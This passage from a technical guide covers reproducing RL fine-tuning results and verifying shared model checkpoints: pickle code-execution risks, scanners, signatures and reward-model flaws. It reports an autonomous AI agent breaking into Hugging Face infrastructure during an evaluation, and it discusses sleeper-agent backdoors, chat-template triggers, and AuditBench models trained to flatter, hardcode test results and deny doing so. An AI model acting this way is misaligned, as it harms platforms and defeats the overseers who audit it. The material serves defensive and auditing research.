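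The algorithms therefore change a model in related ways, but a list of the features one algorithm strengthens is a poor guide to which features another will strengthen. The figure of 0.42 is hard to interpret more precisely because the study includes no correlation between two GRPO runs that differ only in their seed. If that correlation were also around 0.42, the choice of algorithm would make no difference. Most of the 12,288 features also hardly changed, so much of the ranking may reflect noise.

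Broader findings carried over better between configurations. Blocking a small set of features involved in arithmetic lowered GSM8K accuracy by 34 to 37 points under all four. But none of the four configurations uses a value model, and their rewards came from checking answers, not from a reward model. PPO trained on human preferences uses both, so a finding about it would need a separate test.

### Questions to put to a paper

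The questions below start with the problems that have overturned or greatly reduced the most results in the evidence covered so far. There are too few cases to estimate how often each problem occurs.

1. **Did the researchers evaluate the baseline themselves, several times and with the same settings?** Several gains on AIME 2024 disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues did this. A baseline score copied from another paper is a warning sign, especially on a test with fewer than 100 questions.
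2. **Could the starting model do as well with a better prompt or more lenient grading?** Solved examples reduced one gain on GSM8K from 36 points to 1. The paper should report how many answers failed only because of their format.
3. **Do the compared answers or training examples differ in length?** Length explained most of one reported cure for emergent misalignment, and about a third of the gap between PPO and SFT in OpenAI's summarization work. Average lengths are often in an appendix.
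4. **Has anyone checked the data by hand?** Twenty examples were enough to expose the problem in the spurious-rewards dataset.
5. **Did both models run in the same engine, with the same prompt tokens and length limit?** The engine reversed the order of two models in only 1 of 20 cases, but differences of 5 to 17 points arose from hidden defaults.
6. **How many times did the researchers train each method, and did each get the same data and tuning effort?** None of the studies above reversed a result by training with more seeds, but few groups have tried. If a paper reports one run per method, the reader should treat a gap of a few points as unproven.

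## Checking a downloaded checkpoint before loading it

Testing a published model requires downloading a file that somebody else made. Before loading it, the user should ask whether it is the file the authors released, whether it is safe to open, and whether the authors trained it as they describe.

A downloaded checkpoint needs separate checks for whether it is the file its author uploaded, whether it is safe to load, and whether it contains the right weights. The file its author uploaded can still run harmful code if the author, or someone using the author's account, put it there. A harmless file can contain weights from a run with the wrong seed. A stranger can also copy a correctly trained model and add harmful code to the copy.

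### A repository name does not identify a model

Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, which stores every saved state of its files as a commit. A script that specifies only the repository's name downloads files from the newest commit on the default branch, `main`. A branch is a label that the owner can move to another commit at any time.

A commit hash always refers to the same version of a repository. Git computes it from the files, the commit message and the previous commit, so changing a single byte gives a different hash. For large files such as the weights, the repository contains a short pointer with the file's SHA-256 hash, so the commit hash identifies the exact weights too. The website shows only the first seven of the hash's 40 characters. A record should contain all 40, because seven characters allow only 268 million combinations, and an ordinary computer can find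 another commit with the same seven in minutes.

The command for TRL's PPO benchmark in Hugging Face's documentation specifies the repositories of the SFT model and the reward model but no revision, so it loads whatever `main` contains when it runs. The trainer's settings include a path for each model but no revision field. To pin a version, a user has to download a particular commit and give the script the local path.

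It is also unclear which seed this command loads. Huang and colleagues link to four checkpoints for each model size and stage, trained with the seeds 44413, 55513, 66613 and 77713. But `main` in cleanrl's *EleutherAI_pythia-1b-deduped__reward__tldr*, the repository of the 1B reward model, has only three commits: an initial one, one upload of weights and one upload of the tokenizer. It therefore contains a single model, at commit 4d47987. The 1B SFT model in cleanrl's *EleutherAI_pythia-1b-deduped__sft__tldr* has the same layout, at commit 9b00ab4. Neither file listing names a seed. The other seeds have to be on other branches or in other repositories, and a few lines of Python list the branches with their full hashes:

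```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

name = "cleanrl/EleutherAI_pythia-1b-deduped__reward__tldr"
for branch in HfApi().list_repo_refs(name).branches:
    print(branch.name, branch.target_commit)
```

If each seed has its own branch, the user should choose one and record its hash. Comparing that branch's weights with those on `main` shows whether the default branch holds the same seed.

A script that loads cleanrl's 1B policy without specifying a revision might load one of the two over-optimized seeds without warning. The account vwxyzjn, which uploaded the original files, also has a repository with the same name, but its `main` branch has only an initial commit. A script that loads from that repository without specifying a revision should stop with an error, which is better than loading an over-optimized seed unnoticed.

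Other developers document their revisions more clearly. In *Scaling Ladder*, jkminder's model card for a small chat model names the run that `main` mirrors. EleutherAI explains in *pythia 160m seed1* that each model has 154 intermediate checkpoints on branches with names such as `step50000`. These names are easy to use, but the repository owner can still point them at different commits.

A new upload can also remove the link to a run's log. A commit by vwxyzjn in *ppo1* removed the link to the tracked run f4qf8tqs from the model card. A user who had recorded the previous commit, ab22742, could still find the link there.

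### Several copies of the same model

The accounts cleanrl, vwxyzjn and mnoukhov each host a 1B SFT model in a repository named *EleutherAI_pythia-1b-deduped__sft__tldr*. The vwxyzjn file is smaller than cleanrl's, and the file from mnoukhov, a co-author of the paper, is in safetensors format. TRL's developers have also copied the model from cleanrl's `main` to *pythia-1b-deduped-tldr-sft* and cleanrl's reward model to *pythia-1b-deduped-tldr-rm*.

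| Copy | Commit | Weight format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, cleanrl | 9b00ab4 | Pickle, 32-bit | 4.05 GB |
| SFT, vwxyzjn | 20d6d19 | Pickle, 16-bit | 2.09 GB |
| SFT, mnoukhov | 15a82bf | Safetensors | 4.05 GB |
| SFT, TRL | b4a250b | Both | 6.07 GB in total |
| Reward model, cleanrl | 4d47987 | Pickle, 32-bit | 3.64 GB |
| Reward model, TRL | eea158e | Pickle, 32-bit | 3.64 GB |

A user can check much of this from the file sizes before downloading anything. The model has 1.01 billion weights, which take about 4.05 GB at 4 bytes each and 2.02 GB at 2 bytes. The extra 0.07 GB in vwxyzjn's file matches the attention masks of 16 layers (16 × 2,048 × 2,048 bytes). The reward model doesn't need the layer that chooses among 50,304 tokens, so it is 0.41 GB smaller than the SFT model (50,304 × 2,048 weights at 4 bytes each). TRL's SFT repository is about the size of a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy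 together, so a user should check which one the script loads.

File size cannot distinguish one seed from another. The two reward model repositories have different commit hashes because their histories differ, but their weight files should have the same SHA-256 hash if TRL's is an exact duplicate. Converting a file to another format changes its SHA-256 hash even where the weights are the same, so to compare cleanrl's SFT model with vwxyzjn's, a user can round the 32-bit weights to bf16 and check them one by one against the other file's. If all of them match, both files contain the same model.

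Conversion may also have removed a shift in the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues added this shift to give human summaries an average score of 0, and stored it as a bias in the last layer. cleanrl's file uses `GPTNeoXForSequenceClassification`, the standard Transformers class for this type of model, whose last layer has no bias. Losing the shift would change how heavily the fixed score of −1 penalizes unfinished answers. Scoring 300 human summaries is enough to check whether it is missing, since with the paper's standard deviation of about 1.7, this measures their average to within 0.2 points.

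### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Both cleanrl repositories store their weights as `pytorch_model.bin`, a file in Python's pickle format. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. These instructions can fetch a function by name and call it, because PyTorch needs functions to turn raw numbers into weights. An attacker can use the same instructions to call a function that deletes files or sends passwords to another computer. The code runs while Python reads the file, before the user runs the model.

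Hugging Face lists the functions and classes that a pickle file imports. The list for cleanrl's reward model has three entries: an ordered dictionary, a storage type for 32-bit numbers and a function that rebuilds tensors. An ordinary weight file needs all three, so this list is reassuring. A function that starts other programs would be a reason not to load the file.

PyTorch can also limit a pickle file to calling a short list of functions. The setting for this, `weights_only=True`, has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Earlier versions have a security flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that lets a malicious file run code even with this setting on.

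This is a problem for anyone who rebuilds an old environment to reproduce a run. The model card for the TL;DR checkpoint on Hugging Face lists PyTorch 2.2.1, which has the flaw. The user can avoid it by converting the weights to safetensors with a current version of PyTorch, on a machine without passwords or network access, and then loading the converted file in the old environment.

### How common pickle files are, and what scanners miss

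*PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. A restrictive loader could not open 15% of these, which gives users a reason to turn the restriction off. The paper's tool analyzes the library that produced a model and allows only the functions that library needs. In the test, it rejected all of the malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones.

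Scanners look for suspicious imports without running the file. Hugging Face's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories by April 2025 and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or about 3.7%. A suspicious import may be harmless, so this figure is not a count of attacks.

A clean scan is also limited evidence that a file is safe. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways that common machine learning libraries load pickle files, 19 of which existing scanners missed. It also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and 89% of these got past even the best scanner. These figures come from deliberate attempts to evade detection, so they don't measure the share of real attacks that scanners miss. But an attacker can test a file against the same public scanners before uploading it.

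Scans may also cover only part of a repository's history. Protect AI's *EleutherAI / pythia-1b-deduped*, the record for the base model behind these checkpoints, lists five of nine revisions as never scanned, including the one that added the pickle weights. A later revision has been scanned, and its result would apply to the pickle weights if that revision still contained the same file. Someone who pins an old commit should check the scan for that commit or compare the file's hash with one from a scanned revision.

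### What safetensors leaves open

A safetensors file begins with a list of the weights' names, number formats, shapes and positions, followed by the numbers. The format has no way to call a function, so reading the weights does not run code from the file.

At one point, the safetensors version of cleanrl's SFT model was available only as a proposed change, which cleanrl's discussion page listed as an open request from an automatic conversion program. TRL's repository shows that the same program added a safetensors file to the copy of the reward model, but on a separate branch, `refs/pr/1`, at commit f049377. A script that loads `main` doesn't get this file. Users should compare a converted file's weights with the original's before using it.

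Other files in the repository remain a risk even if the weights are in safetensors:

- **Model code.** Some models need Python files from their repository. The option `trust_remote_code=True` runs them with the user's permissions. The configuration can even refer to code in another repository, which fixing the model's revision does not pin. Pythia models don't need this option.
- **Chat template.** Transformers runs this small program in a restricted environment, but in 2024 a flaw in another library, llama-cpp-python, allowed templates to run arbitrary code. A template can also change what the model is told without breaking any restriction. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (2026) reports that altered templates reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average when a trigger was present. Ordinary prompts showed no measurable change, and Hugging Face's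 scans did not detect the templates.
- **Tokenizer files.** These decide which token IDs the model receives. An error here can spoil a run without any attack.

cleanrl's own repositories show how small such an error can be. The file that lists the special tokens has 123 bytes in the SFT repository and 99 in the reward repository. The 24 missing bytes are exactly the length of an entry for a separate padding token. A script that takes its tokenizer from the reward repository may therefore have no padding token and use the end token instead, the shortcut that caused so much trouble in the TL;DR runs.

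### Hashes, signatures and training attestations

Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not who made them. If the hash comes from the same website as the file, an attacker who controls the website can replace both. A matching hash from a paper or another organization's records is stronger evidence that the file has not been replaced.

A signature connects the files to a person or organization. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool, which hashes every file in the model folder and signs the list of hashes. To verify the signature, a user's computer recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list, so it can detect a changed tokenizer as well as changed weights.

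The signer can use a long-term private key or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an existing account and receives a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links a temporary key to that account. A public log records the signature, so a forged one is easier to discover. The user still has to know which account to expect, because a stranger can also produce a valid signature for their own file.

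A training attestation is a signed statement about how a model was trained. It might list the code commit, the data, the settings and the hash of the resulting weights. If the researcher issues it, it shows only that the researcher vouches for these details. It is stronger evidence if the training platform creates it automatically and the researcher cannot edit it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a stronger test, in which the developer keeps intermediate checkpoints and a verifier repeats parts of the training between them. For reinforcement learning, the verifier would also need the recorded rollouts, since regenerated answers would soon differ from the originals.

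| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches a hash noted elsewhere | Who made the file and what it does |
| Signature | A known account signed these exact files | Whether the signer was honest and careful |
| Scanner | The file contains no pattern that the scanner knows | New methods, and the model's behavior |
| Safetensors | Reading the weights runs no code | Other files in the repository |
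| Training attestation | The signer vouches for the code, data and settings | Whether the statement is true |

NVIDIA has signed the models in its own NGC catalog since March 2025, but few research checkpoints come with a signature. None of the complete file listings for the TL;DR models includes a signature. The "verified" label next to cleanrl's commits refers to the commit signatures and doesn't mean that anyone has checked the weights or the training.

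These checkpoints don't have a training attestation either. The closest substitute is the paper's link from each seed to a log. A request for documentation of the SFT model's training and data is open on cleanrl's discussion page. The repository still had no model card when cleanrl's page listed 19 models fine-tuned from it.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. It gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had been involved in the intrusion during an evaluation.

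Users of hosted checkpoints mainly need to know whether the intruder changed any files. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications). *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company had also verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The statement about models is weaker than the one about packages, because finding no sign of changes doesn't mean that someone compared every model with an earlier copy.

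Individual users can make that comparison for the models they need. Hugging Face's download cache names large files by their SHA-256 hash, so a laboratory that downloaded a model before July 2026 already has a record of the original hash. It can recompute the hash of its old copy and compare it with the current file's hash. If they match, the intrusion did not alter that file. TRL's duplicate of the reward model is less useful because it is on the same platform.

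According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face later published a 23-page report on the incident, with contributions from OpenAI. OpenAI's update of 29 July describes work with the security company CrowdStrike to establish what the models did in its own and Hugging Face's networks. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, were to assess the models' behavior. These investigations do not add protections for hosted files. A publisher's signature would provide some protection if the private key were kept outside the platform, because an intruder who replaced a model could not sign the replacement.

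The attack began with a malicious dataset in Hugging Face's data-processing pipeline, according to Mitchell. A dataset that comes with its own loading script needs the same precautions as custom model code, but researchers often treat data as harmless and inspect only model files.

### Reflection 70B

A genuine and harmless file can still be the wrong model, as the release of Reflection 70B shows. Matt Shumer, head of HyperWrite, announced it on 5 September 2024 as the best open model in the world. It was supposed to be a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that had learned to notice and correct its own mistakes. Glaive, a company led by Sahil Chaudhary, had supplied the training data.

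Outsiders who downloaded the weights could not reproduce the announced scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis found the model did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer attributed this to a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private version, which did better. But those testers could only send it prompts, so they could not tell which weights produced the answers.

Chaudhary published a review on 2 October 2024, with the weights, training data and evaluation code. In his new tests, some scores were close to the announced ones, but the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, and on GSM8K from 99.2% to 95.2%. He blamed an error in the evaluation program, which used another language model to check whether an answer matched the correct one. If that request failed or returned anything other than "yes" or "no", the program counted the answer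 as correct.

This error would explain both differences only if the check had failed on about 30% of the wrong MATH answers and 83% of the wrong GSM8K answers. The GSM8K figure is surprisingly high, so the error may not be the whole explanation. The scores in the review also came from the developers' side, so a lasting claim would need an independent test.

No file integrity check would have exposed any of this, because the first upload came from the publisher itself and could have carried a valid signature. Outsiders noticed the problem by running the model on public benchmarks and comparing it with its supposed starting model.

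### Hidden triggers

Benchmarks can miss behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to behave this way and found that the hidden behavior could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke it. The last method taught some models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

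Adding more ordinary test questions does little to help find a trigger. If a trigger occurs in one in a million normal prompts, a test with 10,000 of them has about a 99% chance of missing it and giving the model a clean result.

Looking inside the model may work better. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reports that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity separated triggered from normal behavior almost perfectly. But Anthropic had built these models and knew what to look for, so it is uncertain whether the method would find an unknown trigger in someone else's checkpoint.

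Nothing indicates that the TL;DR checkpoints contain a trigger. For any model from an unknown source, the practical protection is to limit what it can do, for example by running it without passwords, network access or tools it doesn't need.

### A loading procedure

1. **Choose the revision.** List the branches, find the seed in the paper or log, and write down the full commit hash.
2. **Download without loading.** Fetch the files at that commit, compute the SHA-256 hash of each, and compare the hashes with a record from outside the platform if one exists. Verify any signature against the account that the authors name.
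3. **Read the small files.** Look for Python code, references to other repositories and an unusual chat template. Leave `trust_remote_code` off unless someone has read the code at a fixed revision.
4. **Avoid opening pickle files on a normal workstation.** Use a safetensors version if its origin is clear. Otherwise inspect the imports, scan the file and convert it in isolation.
5. **Load the model and read the warnings.** Transformers may fill missing layers with random numbers and continue. If this happens to the last layer of a reward model, its scores are meaningless.
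6. **Compare the text and token IDs.** Use one prompt from the original log and check the end and padding tokens too.
7. **Test a known result.** For the 1B reward model, this is an accuracy of 0.628 on the full TL;DR validation set. A random sample of 1,000 pairs gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points, which is enough to detect an untrained model but not to identify the seed. For a policy, read samples and compare its score and KL with the end of the log.
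8. **Keep the exact files.** An owner can delete a repository or rewrite its history, and a recorded hash cannot bring the files back. Store a copy and enter its hashes in the run's manifest.

The first three steps take a few minutes for a 1B model, apart from the download. If step 7 gives a different result, the user should recheck the revision and the tokenizer before suspecting an error in the release, because those two are the easiest to get wrong.

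## Using shared checkpoints in safety studies

A checkpoint can pass every loading check and still be a poor basis for a study. Its developers may have reported its weaknesses, but researchers who download it often don't look them up. The 1B reward model for TL;DR has this problem. TRL's PPO benchmark and a 2025 paper use it, and a 2026 paper probably does too.

### What the TL;DR reward model passes on

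The two most serious weaknesses Huang and colleagues reported in the model are its near-chance accuracy (0.508) on batch 11 of the human comparisons and its low agreement (about 0.4) with GPT-3.5.

Choosing another seed does not help with batch 11, because all four seeds did about equally badly (standard deviation 0.01). The larger reward models did better, with 0.603 at 2.8B and 0.653 at 6.9B. On batch 13, however, the 1B model beat both, so its errors are not just those of the larger models with more noise added.

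Suppose the policy writes two summaries of a post, and the reward model gives the better one the higher score with probability p. Training then pushes the policy toward the better summary with probability p and toward the worse one with probability 1 − p. The net push toward the better summary is 2p − 1, which is 0.256 at the reward model's overall accuracy of 0.628 but 0.016 at its batch 11 accuracy of 0.508. On summaries like those in batch 11, the policy learns almost nothing about what people prefer, though it still learns to write whatever scores highly. Huang and colleagues found little documentation of how the batches differ, so later users can't easily tell whether their own summaries resemble batch 11.

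The reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 is surprisingly low, at 0.4. If two judges each agree with people more than half the time and make their mistakes independently, they also agree with each other more than half the time. The low agreement therefore suggests that the reward model and GPT-3.5 tend to make mistakes on different pairs, or that something went wrong in the measurement. A user can check this by giving 1,000 pairs to both the reward model and a current judge and comparing their choices.

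These weaknesses don't make the model useless, since PPO with this reward model clearly improved the summaries in TRL's benchmark.

### Two papers that built on it

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) proposes KLQ, an alternative to PPO. KLQ trains the model to predict the reward, minus the KL penalty, that each possible next token will lead to. The policy's own probabilities are part of this prediction, so improving the prediction also changes the policy.

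In their appendix, Brown and colleagues name cleanrl's repositories for the 1B SFT model and the 1B reward model, but don't specify a revision. They probably used the reward model on the default branch, commit 4d47987. The code could confirm this, but the paper has a placeholder where the link should be. They acknowledge that it was hard to evaluate or guarantee the quality of the models they downloaded, and add that in a more robust study, researchers would train their own.

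KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards at a similar KL, yet GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's answers at every KL coefficient tested. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ handles the KL penalty in a more principled way. Another possible explanation is that the reward model's scores are a poor guide to the judge's preferences, in which case two policies with equal scores can differ in quality. But KLQ also won on Anthropic's dialogue data, which used a different reward model based on GPT-2, so the TL;DR reward model can't be the whole explanation. The evidence is also thin, because each win rate comes from 32 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

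Brown and colleagues also found that KLQ worked about best with λ at 0.95, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues had found that PPO worked best with λ at 1. The two groups used different algorithms and reward models, and either difference could explain why the best values differ.

*ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes PPO's clipping. When a token's probability ratio passes the limit, PPO stops pushing it further, while ANO pushes it back. The paper describes its reward model only as a fine-tuned Pythia 1B that matches "the standard CleanRL setup", and doesn't name a repository or revision. The model is probably cleanrl's, but it could be TRL's copy or one the researchers trained themselves.

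| | TRL's PPO benchmark | Brown and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | cleanrl, 1B | cleanrl, 1B | Pythia 1B, repository not named |
| Revision | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Episodes | 1,000,000 | 75,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Batch | 512 on eight GPUs | 192 | 64 |
| Initial learning rate | 3e-6 | 1.41e-5 | 3e-6 |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |

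The missing revisions also make the logged rewards hard to compare. On the validation pairs, the 1B reward models gave an average score of 2.1, but this average had a standard deviation of 0.9 between seeds, so models trained with different seeds can give the same summary quite different scores.

Zhang and colleagues say that their settings follow TRL's standard setup, but their batch is an eighth of the size the benchmark used on eight GPUs, so their runs made eight times as many updates. Their PPO policy ended at a KL of 54.0, and their ANO policy at 39.5. In the runs by Huang and colleagues, a 1B policy with a KL of about 50 had already collapsed. Zhang and colleagues' PPO policy had not collapsed, since the judge gave its summaries an average of 6.76 out of 10. But it may have drifted far enough to become less accurate, and ANO's lead was largest on faithfulness to the post, at 1.36 points.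 ANO may therefore have won partly because it exploited a weak reward model less than PPO did. Its lead could be smaller with a better reward model or the usual batch size.

Zhang and colleagues treat the training reward model as a compromised evaluator and have a separate language model grade summaries of 300 posts. This makes the evaluation more trustworthy, but the policies still learned from the compromised model's scores. ANO scored 0.83 points higher than PPO overall, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 1.02. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of posts, because each method had a single training run. One PPO run is a weak baseline, given the failed 1B runs of Huang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues call their results suggestive.

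### The AuditBench training error

Some shared models are deliberately flawed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, so that researchers can test whether their auditing methods find these behaviors. One is constant flattery, and another is writing the expected test results into a program when the programming task is impossible.

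Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all of them not to admit the behavior, half with SFT and half with KTO, a preference method that learns from separate good and bad examples. With 14 behaviors and two methods at each stage, there are 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

To measure how hard these models are to audit, Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 question each one and make ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. Adding the best tool, which has the model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%.

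Audit success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over the tools, 51.3% of audits succeeded on models trained with documents and SFT, but only 22.2% on those trained with conversations and KTO. On the harder group, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

On average, the target text in 11.2% of the training pairs was reportedly a user's message instead of the assistant's answer. This error reportedly appeared almost only in the KTO-trained models, which the developers retrained before rerunning the experiments.

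An error that affects only one side of a comparison is especially harmful. One of the benchmark's main findings is that KTO-trained models are harder to audit than SFT-trained ones. If only the KTO models had faulty data, the fault could explain part of the difference. It could also directly distort the results of one of the tools, which has the model write the user's next message, because the faulty pairs trained the model on users' messages. Nobody could have predicted whether this would make the tool more or less successful, so the models had to be retrained.

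Looking at the data would probably have revealed the error. If 11.2% of the targets are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 91% chance of containing at least one of them, and a sample of 50 has a 99.7% chance. The repair takes much more work, because a full rerun requires 5,824 audits (28 KTO-trained Llama models, 13 tool configurations and 16 audits for each combination). The investigator can write about 25,000 tokens per audit, or about 146 million in total.

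When the developers replace the weights, the results of studies that used the earlier ones stay the same. Results from the SFT-trained models alone probably still hold, but experiments that used the KTO-trained models or compared the two groups have to be repeated. To tell which results are affected, a researcher has to know which weights each study used. The paper's announcement of the release lists the models, training data and code but gives no version number. If the corrected models kept the old names, researchers can distinguish them from the earlier ones only by revision.

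A user should therefore check when the weights in each repository last changed, and compare the hashes with those of any older copy. If the model card doesn't mention a correction, it is best to ask the developers before using the KTO-trained models. The same applies to the developers' Qwen 3 14B versions. These were trained on the same datasets, so they could have the same fault, and agreement between the Llama and Qwen models would not rule it out.

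### Open replications of safety findings

The open replications of Anthropic's 2025 result on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) reproduced the cheating on programming tasks, but it is still unclear whether the cheating leads to wider misbehavior. A replication that finds no wider misbehavior may have tested too few answers. If none of 300 answers is bad, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). If the true rate is 0.5%, a test of this size finds nothing 22% of the time. If the trained checkpoint is public, other researchers can extend the test by generating more answers, which takes far less compute than repeating the training.

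Auditing research has more complete public materials. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden goal in Anthropic's original auditing game, and the open copy of that game's model lets other groups run similar audits. AuditBench adds behaviors and also releases the investigator and the evaluation code.

AuditBench's results suggest that success on one such model is a poor predictor of success on the next. One method from the original game has the model write the user's messages. In AuditBench, this method did no better than ordinary chat when the investigator used it unaided, but the success rate rose to 53.2% when a second model supplied many different starting points. Tools for examining the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained with documents and SFT, but lowered it by about 4 points for KTO-trained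 models.

These models can't settle the dispute over reward hacking, because none of them acquired its behavior through reinforcement learning. The model that writes test results into its programs learned to do so from examples or descriptions. It can be used to test whether an auditor notices such cheating, but it can't be used to measure how often reinforcement learning produces cheating or whether the cheating spreads. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviors trained this narrowly may be easier to find than ones that develop more gradually.

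### When to reuse and when to retrain

| Aim of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Repeat a published figure | Reuse the exact revision |
| Compare two training algorithms | Start both from the same checkpoints, then repeat with another reward model |
| Test whether an auditing method works | Reuse models trained in several different ways |
| Estimate how often training causes a behavior | Retrain with several seeds |
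| Measure something that a known flaw affects | Replace or retrain the flawed model |

For 1B models, cost is rarely a good reason to accept a known flaw. A KLQ or PPO run by Brown and colleagues took about five hours on four A100 GPUs, or 21 GPU-hours. Zhang and colleagues needed about 60 hours per run, apparently on one H100, since they used the single-GPU batch size of 64. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, these runs would cost about $53 and $150.

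Training a new reward model takes even less compute. The 92,858 TL;DR pairs contain at most 119 million tokens, including padding. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a 1B model needs about 7 × 10^17 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about half an hour.

But a new 1B model would probably also do poorly on batch 11, because all four published seeds do. The published 6.9B reward model is a better choice. It did better on that batch, agreed with GPT-3.5 far more often, and was trained on the same comparisons. By the same kind of estimate, scoring a million summaries with it takes about 5.4 GPU-hours, compared with 0.8 for the 1B model. The difference adds less than a tenth to the computing time of a 60-hour run, although the larger model also needs about 12 GB more memory.

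A 70B model's frozen weights alone take up 140 GB in a 16-bit format, so even a small training run needs several GPUs. A group that wants to test an auditing method on a model of this size should normally reuse the published models and spend its budget on more audits.

### Minimum checks before relying on a checkpoint

**A user should recompute a reported score** that matters for the study. For the TL;DR reward model, the user should calculate accuracy for each batch as well as the average, because the average hides the problem with batch 11. The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. Sheshadri and colleagues measured each model's behavior in 50 scenarios. If they report a rate of 80% and the user finds 60% in another 50 scenarios, the 20-point difference is only slightly larger than its margin of error, 17.5 points. If the user tests 200 scenarios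 instead, the margin falls to about 13 points.

**Testing both the checkpoint and its base model for the behavior helps show whether training strengthened it.** Sheshadri and colleagues compared 56 trained models with the original Llama model, and each showed its trained behavior more strongly than the original did. Some behaviors, such as flattery, may already be common in the base model. If the trained model flatters users in 20 of 50 scenarios and the base model does so in 15, chance could explain the difference.

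Both models need the same system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. AuditBench's models play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and the developers assign them this role in the system prompt. Without that prompt, a user might not see the behavior and might wrongly conclude that the checkpoint is faulty.

A safety study that uses shared checkpoints should repeat its main result on a second seed or model family. A second seed shows whether the result depends on one unusual run, but it can't reveal a weakness that all seeds share, such as the 1B reward model's trouble with batch 11. A larger model or one from another family might reveal it, but only if the weakness doesn't come from the training data. All the TL;DR reward models learned from OpenAI's comparisons, so finding a fault in those comparisons would take a reward model trained on different data.

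## Publishing a run so that others can check it

Researchers know about the weaknesses of the 1B TL;DR reward model because Huang and colleagues published its accuracy on each batch and the two runs that failed. If they had released only their best policy, nobody could have found these weaknesses. Developers should decide what to publish before training starts, because much of it is hard to recover later, and nobody can regenerate the exact answers a policy was trained on.

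### What to release

| Item | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Final weights from every seed, including failed runs | How often training fails and how much the result varies |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When a behavior appeared |
| Reward model, or the code of the reward function | Whether the policy exploits a flaw in the scoring |
| Prompts, example answers and preference pairs | Whether the behavior was already in the data |
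| Logs and manifest | Which settings were in force, and whether the weights belong to the run |
| Raw rollouts with rewards and errors | How many answers failed, and what another scoring rule would give |
| Evaluation code, answers and judge's verdicts | Whether the score follows from the answers |
| Known errors | Which results to avoid relying on |

Developers leave out failed runs more often than anything else. Verma organizes his book around them and labels each number with the strength of its evidence and the path to its manifest. In one of his runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Weights from such a run are also useful because other researchers can use them to test whether their monitoring methods detect the failure.

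Intermediate checkpoints take up the most space. For a 1B policy with four seeds, the final weights need about 8 GB in a 16-bit format, and ten intermediate checkpoints per seed add 81 GB. For a 70B policy, forty intermediate checkpoints would take 5.6 TB. A developer who can't store that many can keep three or four per run, at points fixed in advance. The manifest, the evaluation outputs and the list of known errors are small enough to publish with any model.

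A fuller release helps others find which stage of training caused a behavior. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI both built chat models on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Meta published its chat model's weights, but not the data or reward model used to train it. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute published the training data, the code, the evaluation suite and the checkpoints after SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. Suppose each final model flatters users in 40% of test conversations and the base model does so in 10%. With Tülu 3, a researcher can also test the checkpoints in between. If the rate is 35% after SFT and 38% after preference training, reinforcement learning added little, and the researcher can search the SFT data for the cause. With Meta's chat model, the researcher can test only the base and final models, and can't tell from those which stage caused the increase.

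Tülu 3 still depends on a base model whose training data is not public. The institute's OLMo models are more open because their pretraining data is public too.

### The audit of 50 repositories

Masters and colleagues argue that researchers should publish rollouts as well as scores. Their main evidence is an audit in which no repository reported failed or skipped runs beside its headline score. They chose repositories whose own code computes a publishable number, pinned each to one commit in April 2026, and looked for seven ways failures can disappear.

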